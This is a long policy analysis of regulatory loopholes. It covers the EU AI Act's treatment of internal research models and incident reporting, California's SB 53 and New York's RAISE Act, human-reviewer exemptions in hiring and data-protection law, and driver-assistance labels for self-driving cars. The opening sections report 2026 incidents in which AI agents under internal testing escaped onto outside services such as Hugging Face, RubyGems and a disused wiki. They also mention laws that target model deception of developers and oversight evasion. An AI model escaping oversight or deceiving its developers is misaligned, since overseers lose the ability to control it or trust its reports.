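In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. No company has yet had to defend itself against that argument.

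In the Commission's view, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes that the Office has the powers it needs. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market and putting them into service.

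The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pistillo separates whether the Act covers an internal model from what a provider must do before releasing a covered model. The lifecycle rule concerns only the second question. Suppose a company trains two models and both escape in July. It releases one in October and cancels the other. A narrow reading would mean that the company had lifecycle duties for the first model but never for the second, although nobody could have told them apart in July. It would also let the company take a model out of the Act by cancelling its release after the escape.

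The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models reduce this gap. They treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, before and after it reaches the market. The provider's duties for a commercial version would therefore also cover an internal research version from the same run. The gap remains for a model that the company trains in a new run and never releases, at least if Pistillo's argument from Recital 97 fails.

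The Office's remedies are also poorly suited to unreleased models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an internal model isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. A fine would still be effective, because the same companies sell other models in Europe.

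### Which incidents must a company report?

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code of Practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

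OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one at RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Some coverage calls this a clear breach of the Act, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, which fits the evidence better than the idea that OpenAI ignores the duty altogether.

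Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had, but the spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because a report filed after the press coverage would be weak evidence that the reporting system works. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines concern security breaches and serious harm, and that a disused website full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

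A company that has classified a model as research can also classify what the model did as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, rather than as a serious incident. OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment and the Hugging Face incident as a security incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

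### Laws that name internal use

California avoided part of the problem by writing internal use into its law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

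SB 53 applies to using a model as well as releasing it, so a company cannot avoid the law by arguing that it never released the model. But some duties do not apply to internal use. A company must publish the detailed report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party.

SB 53 names internal use, but it might also have missed most of the 2026 incidents because its reporting threshold is far above the harm they caused. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model's deception of its own developer, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Four days without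 new accounts at RubyGems would not meet the injury test.

Another weakness is that a developer's safety framework can be ambiguous about when its safeguards apply. In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said the group had misread it, because the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods.

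That dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's own framework, and OpenAI could not have avoided SB 53 by calling the model research. The law holds each company to the framework it wrote, so a vague framework gives the company some of the freedom that a vague exemption would.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined deploying a model to include using it, except for training and evaluation, and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53. The agreed version drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks, as California does. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California,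 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

A third state, Illinois, has gone further into the development process with an AI safety act that lists development itself among its triggers, according to Zhang Ying in 虎嗅网. Zhang adds that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment, and that regulators reach earlier stages mostly through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Zhang expects lawmakers to create a new legal role, a kind of "quasi-provider", for a company that has a powerful model but has not yet put it on the market.

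### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

A company can also make it unclear whether a model has been released by giving the public access to it while calling it unfinished. This label has little effect under the AI Act, since a free trial version can still be on the market. It matters more for voluntary promises, because the company that made a promise usually decides when it must be kept.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on the capabilities, limits and risks of significant new models when they released them to the public. In Seoul in 2024, Google made further commitments to be transparent about safety. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, at first mainly to paying subscribers, and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card, the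 document that normally describes a model's testing and limits.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that there was no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model's safety, that such limited releases let it collect feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and made the model generally available in June. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

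The label delayed the card, since Google gave it as the reason. The card still came out before general availability, which was earlier than Google's own rule required. A missing card doesn't prove that the tests were missing, but people outside Google could not check the tests during the weeks when the model was new and anybody with an account could use it. Doshi's explanation would have fit an experiment with a few hundred invited users better. A rule based on the number of users would have required the card within days, whatever Google called the release.

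### Keeping the strongest models inside

By 2026, AI companies also had safety reasons for not releasing a model. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because its ability to find and exploit software flaws made a general release dangerous. Many people suspected hype at the time, as 虎嗅网 recalls, but the summer's incidents made the concern harder to dismiss. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Current and former employees of the large laboratories had also been warning publicly about AI's risks.

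The case for keeping a model inside the company is strongest when the danger comes from customers. Criminals cannot use a model to attack a hospital if they have no access to it, and software companies gain time to repair the flaws it can find. Withholding a model does much less to prevent harm from its own behaviour. The agents that reached Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and the model with the broadest confirmed role had never been released.

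A company that sells a model in Europe has to assess the model's systemic risks under the AI Act, but one that keeps the model for its own researchers can argue that it has no such duty. Until recently, withholding a model was an unattractive way to avoid compliance costs, because the company gave up all the revenue from selling it. As models get better at research, companies give up less by withholding them, since a model that speeds up work on its successor is valuable even without customers. A company might then withhold its best model for good safety reasons and take it outside the Act's protection without intending to avoid regulation.

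## Does a human reviewer take an automated decision outside the rules?

A human reviewer takes an automated decision outside some rules, because several laws apply only when software decides alone or counts for most of the decision. An employer that uses the CV ranker can try to avoid such a law by having a recruiter approve the ranking, or by saying that the recruiter treats it as one factor among several. Whether this works depends on how the law defines the human's role and who checks the employer's description of it. New York City's law on hiring software has applied since July 2023, so it has an unusually long record.

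### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor one only has to publish it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

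Software counts as such a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, those words would cover almost any ranking that a recruiter consults. The Department, which enforces the law, confined them to three situations in its final rule of April 2023:

- The employer relies solely on the output.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
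- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's judgment.

The first draft, from September 2022, also covered employers that used the output to "modify" a conclusion. The Department dropped that word in December 2022, as Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC’s Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* points out. A recruiter who moves a candidate from the top of the interview list to the middle after seeing a low score has arguably modified a judgment without overruling it.

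*New York City Revises Audit Rules for AI-Enabled Systems Used in Hiring* (2023), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggested that under the revision employers might be exempt if a tool's output was one of several criteria. *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023), from the law firm Proskauer, concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one. The Department loosened the part of the test about people's role in the decision, but the final rule also tightened the part about technology by widening the definition of machine learning.

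The rule on weights lets an employer skip the audit even though software can determine nearly all of the result. Suppose an employer adds the ranker's score to a recruiter's score and gives each half the weight. The employer doesn't need an audit because the ranker doesn't outweigh the other criterion. But if the recruiter gives almost everybody seven out of ten while the ranker's scores run from one to ten, the ranker determines the order of the list, even though the weights are equal.

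A later interview does not by itself exempt an employer from the audit requirement. The Department's notice gives the example of a tool that screens CVs early in the process, which needs an audit even though it doesn't make the final hiring decision. The requirement depends on the recruiter's part in the screening itself, which the employer assesses. Wright and colleagues observe in *Null Compliance* (2024) that two employers can use identical software and have different duties because they describe their internal procedures differently. The law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge either description.

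### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. They randomly sampled 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or ran large internship programmes. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might.

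The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that had open jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can conclude from the missing reports that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published report may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't count the violators because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

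Consumer Reports then emailed the employers a survey on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. Some may really have used no automated tools, and 26 replies from 391 employers are too few to generalise from. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This is the most straightforward way to avoid the law, and probably what some of the law's supporters would have wanted.

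Other employers misunderstood what takes a tool outside the rule. Several posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That doesn't exempt them, because the rule also covers a tool given more weight than any other factor. One employer published a full bias audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, while a bad ratio on a public website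 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the Department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. These concerned matters such as the bias auditors' independence, their data and the quality of their work, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

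The result of one against 17 is embarrassing, but it is little evidence about employers that use a human reviewer to stay outside the law. All 32 companies had already published an audit, and the Department had taken their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had decided its recruiters outweighed its software would not have been on those lists. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports the more relevant finding that the Department did not consistently use the city's technology office when it had to determine whether a tool met the definition.

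The Department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two about such tools in the whole period. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the score had. Those who wanted to complain would have had trouble, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the Department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

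After the audit, the Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which might reveal that a recruiter gives every candidate a seven. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

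Enforcement may become tougher under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the Department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, with algorithmic decisions among its early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill filed in May, described in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), would create an office inside the Department to handle complaints about AI. These measures don't change the definition, so an employer that really does weigh the ranker and the recruiter equally would still be outside the law, even with tougher enforcement.

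### Scores, drivers and Article 22

European data protection law has a narrower trigger than New York's law, but courts have read it more strictly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which for decisions based on contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

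Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might add a human reviewer to avoid it. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines revised in 2018, writing that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

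The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had assessed her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decision, since the bank decided whether to lend.

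The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that understood the score would have no duty to explain it, and the lender that had the duty would not know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan, so the loan officer's involvement rarely changed the outcome.

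The judgment doesn't define "strongly", but the Court's test looks at the score's actual influence on the outcome, which makes the 50/50 formula much less useful. A ranker that in practice determines the order of the list could meet that test whatever its nominal weight. Under the judgment, the company that produces the score can also be responsible, whereas New York City regulates only the employers and employment agencies that use it.

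In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that employees in a specialist team had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic and had provided too little information about what they knew and did.

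In the Ola case, the court treated deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions, along with the fraud scores and earnings profiles that the company's software assigned to drivers. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind all three.

Neither court had to find that anyone had lied about the human's role. In Amsterdam, Uber argued that humans had reviewed its decisions, but it lost on that point because it couldn't document the review. A New York employer using the same defence rarely has to document anything.

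### California, Colorado and Connecticut

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs, credit, housing and health care. People have a right to be told in advance, to learn how the technology was used on them and, with exceptions, to opt out.

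The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Under the regulator's definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a list with one click fails at least the requirement to analyse it.

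An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. The regulator removed this provision in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost. As a result, California's rules define the human reviewer strictly but don't apply at all to a business whose reviewer meets that definition.

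Other states have tried to regulate systems that influence a decision, even when a human makes it. Colorado's AI act of 2024 covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, so a human signature alone would not have taken a system outside the act. The legislature delayed that act and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new act covers technology that materially influences such decisions, and it gives people a route to human review after an adverse result. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also applies when a system's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. This wider coverage comes with lighter duties. As the Washington Legal Foundation explains, Connecticut requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audit.

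Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. This avoids much of the argument over human review, because an employer gains little by adding a recruiter if the combined process still discriminates.

### When the provider declares that a system is low-risk

Under the EU AI Act, appointing a human reviewer doesn't take a high-risk system outside the Act, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to such systems. But a provider can declare under Article 6(3) that a listed system is not high-risk, and some of the possible grounds for this depend on what a human does.

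The general condition is that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example | The human's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories | A person makes the assessment |
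| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a finished report | A person has already done the work |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking whether a teacher's grades deviate from that teacher's usual pattern | A person must properly review a finding before it replaces or influences the earlier assessment |
| It performs a preparatory task | Translating or indexing files for an official | A person makes the assessment afterwards |

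Having a human make the final decision does not by itself meet any of these conditions. A system that recommends whom to admit to a university influences the outcome even if an admissions officer signs every letter. The CV ranker, which profiles people, would probably fail to meet the conditions regardless of what its maker wrote about recruiters.

The declaration is weak because the provider makes it before anyone uses the system. The maker of the grade checker can honestly write that teachers will review each flagged grade. If a school later changes the grades automatically, the description is wrong, but the school didn't write it and may never have read it. The provider is predicting how users will behave, and it has a commercial interest in predicting that they will be careful.

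Under Article 6(4), the provider must still document its assessment and register the system, which at least leaves a record. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty as part of the 2026 amendments, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators kept it during negotiations. They also simplified the information that providers must submit.

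The EU register addresses part of the problem that Wright and colleagues identified. In New York, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it leaves no record of that decision, but an EU provider that uses Article 6(3) will have to register. An authority can then pick systems from the register and examine how customers use them. If it finds that a provider misclassified a system to circumvent the rules, it can impose a fine. However, a provider that says its software isn't on the list of sensitive uses still leaves no entry in the register.

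Two versions of the same hiring process show how far the laws differ. In one, a recruiter approves the ranker's list with a single click. In the other, a trained recruiter reads every application, scores it and gives that score the same weight as the ranker's.

| Law | One-click approval | Careful recruiter, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Outside |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably outside, unless the ranker still determines the result |
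| California's privacy rules | Covered | Outside, if the recruiter can change the decision |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Covered | Covered, because the ranker profiles people |

All five laws cover the recruiter who only clicks. An employer that escapes them with such a recruiter does so because nobody has looked.

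### Do reviewers change the result?

Laws that exempt reviewed decisions rely on reviewers to catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Experiments on hiring give reason to doubt that they will. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or unbiased AI. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant.

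The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real job was at stake. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Their oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and when the AI was fair, their own prejudices still affected the result.

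Better software can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess CVs with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, apparently because they paid less attention. This is a problem for any law that exempts decisions reviewed by a human, because the tools have improved considerably since then.

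*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no general tendency among Dutch participants, who included civil servants, to follow an algorithm more than a human adviser. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. Review seems to help most when the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

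Unlike the reviewers in these experiments, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna appear to have had almost no time to look. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal records of a system that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments the insurer was willing to pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

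At that speed, 300,000 denials take doctors about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That may answer the charge that patients went untreated, but patients could still be billed for the treatment. It also doesn't explain what a doctor can assess in 1.2 seconds. The software was much simpler than a modern AI model, but a regulator would have learned just as little from the signatures if it had been more advanced.

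### How to recognise a real review

Employers and insurers can fairly reply that these are cases of bad review, and that good review exists. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, probably because they could also see the report and the family's records.

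There is a good argument for lighter rules when human reviewers actually assess a system's recommendations. If an employer has the same duties whether its recruiters assess the recommendations or just approve them, it has less reason to pay for the time a proper assessment takes. The question is what evidence an employer should need to qualify for the lighter rules, and a job description that says "human in the loop" is clearly not enough.

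A reviewer's authority is the easiest thing to check on paper and to fake. A recruiter may have the formal power to overrule the ranker but need a manager's signature each time, or may have to explain every decision to disagree with it but none to agree. An investigator would learn more from the screens the recruiter uses than from the contract.

A reviewer needs information beyond the score to disagree with it sensibly. The Allegheny workers had other records, but a recruiter who sees only a name and a "62" can do little except agree, however much time the employer allows.

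Review time is easy to measure because most software already logs it. If a recruiter has four hours for 400 applications, the average is 36 seconds each, which may be enough to reject someone without a required licence but not to compare two careers. The distribution of times is more informative than the average, because a reviewer might reasonably approve obvious cases quickly and spend ten minutes on a difficult one. If nearly every case takes about a second, it is hard to believe that the reviewer is assessing them.

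Override rates are the most tempting evidence and the hardest to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is reviewing, or that the software is very good. A higher rate doesn't settle the matter either. Let e be the share of cases in which the software is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The override rate is then

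ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases. A careful reviewer who corrects half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct results overrides 6.8% of all results (5% + 1.8%). A reviewer who overturns 6.8% of all results at random has the same override rate but makes the process less accurate.

To tell whether recruiters correct a ranker's mistakes, somebody has to know which results were wrong. An employer could add test applications and plant errors in their ranking, such as a well-qualified candidate near the bottom of the list, then count how many its recruiters correct. If they correct 50 out of 100 while rarely changing correct results, the review is useful, but if they correct only seven, the ranker is making the decision. The test applications would have to be realistic, and recruiters would have to be unaware of them. This costs money, though probably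 less than the lawsuits that employers already worry about.

Even a reviewer who passes a planted-error test may share the software's prejudices, as the professionals in Italy and Germany did. A planted error shows whether recruiters notice an obvious mistake, but if they and the ranker both slightly undervalue the same group, that shows up only in the results for many applicants. New York's bias audit measures those results, but an employer there can avoid publishing them by giving its recruiter half the weight in the decision.

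## How have self-driving car companies used the driver-assistance label?

Self-driving car companies have used the driver-assistance label to run cars that steer and brake themselves on California's streets without the permits the state requires for autonomous vehicles. Uber tried this in 2016 and had to stop within about a week. Tesla has done it for years, and since July 2025 it has also carried paying passengers under that label.

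The label comes from a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human only has to take over when the system signals. At Levels 4 and 5, no human needs to take over. California's permit and reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3.

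A finished Level 2 car is hard to tell from an unfinished Level 4 car, because in both, the software drives while somebody in the driver's seat watches for mistakes.

### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in modified Volvos that it called self-driving, with its own employees in the front seats. It had not applied for the $150 testing permit that 20 companies already held.

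Uber relied on the wording of California's 2012 law, which defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber's cars still needed monitoring, so Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, concluded that they were not autonomous and, like a Tesla on Autopilot, did not need a permit.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected at the time that this reading would defeat the law. California has rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and if the driver's monitoring made a car non-autonomous, those rules would apply to no car at all. Smith repeats the point in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022). To avoid the problem, he suggests reading the statute to treat a prototype as already able to drive without a human, but not yet safely, which is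 why the human is there.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber on the first day to stop. Uber refused, and on 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, saying Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. The DMV offered to help Uber get a permit, but the next day the company loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. No court ruled on Uber's argument.

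### The crash in Tempe

Arizona required neither a special permit nor regular reports for tests with a human driver. Uber was carrying passengers in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, by February 2017. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its Volvos, driving itself through the city, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. It then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, discarding its record of her movement each time. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking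 Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Police concluded the driver had been streaming a television show.

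The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had assessed the risks badly and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The investigators also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as factors. They recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and to include a plan for managing the risk of inattentive drivers.

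Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber was able to replace a state that required a permit with one that didn't in about a day, and Arizona knew little about what Uber was doing there. But these events don't show that Herzberg would have lived if Uber had stayed in California. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, and put cars back on the roads of San Francisco while it kept testing in Arizona. California's rules for tests with a driver required training, insurance and annual reports of how often the driver had to take over. They did not require the state to examine how the software classified pedestrians, or forbid testing with only one operator in the car.

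The reports might still have helped, because outsiders could have compared Uber's record with its competitors', and a bad comparison might have led Uber to keep the second person in the car. This is a guess, though, and Arizona's climate and wide roads also attracted developers that had no dispute with California. The NTSB's narrower conclusion, that weak state oversight contributed to the crash, has the best support.

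### Tesla's classification

Tesla has used much the same argument as Uber, with more success. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, its lawyers classified the software it sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2. They said the feature for city streets would still be Level 2 at its general release to customers. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public that the company's cars would soon drive themselves.

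The DMV accepted the classification at first, but in January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering because of recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of outside experts. Shekhawat and Kalia (2022) explain in *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* that if the DMV reclassified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on a public road, even one under manual control, and the state would publish the reports.

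No reclassification followed. Tesla holds the DMV's basic permit for testing with a driver, but *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the company recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year running. Permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). Tesla's customers were using FSD on the same roads throughout, but none of those miles counted as test miles because Tesla classes FSD as driver assistance.

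### A robotaxi with a chauffeur

A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers in California. Tesla applied to run a service with human drivers, and in March 2025 it received a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine companies hold, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*.

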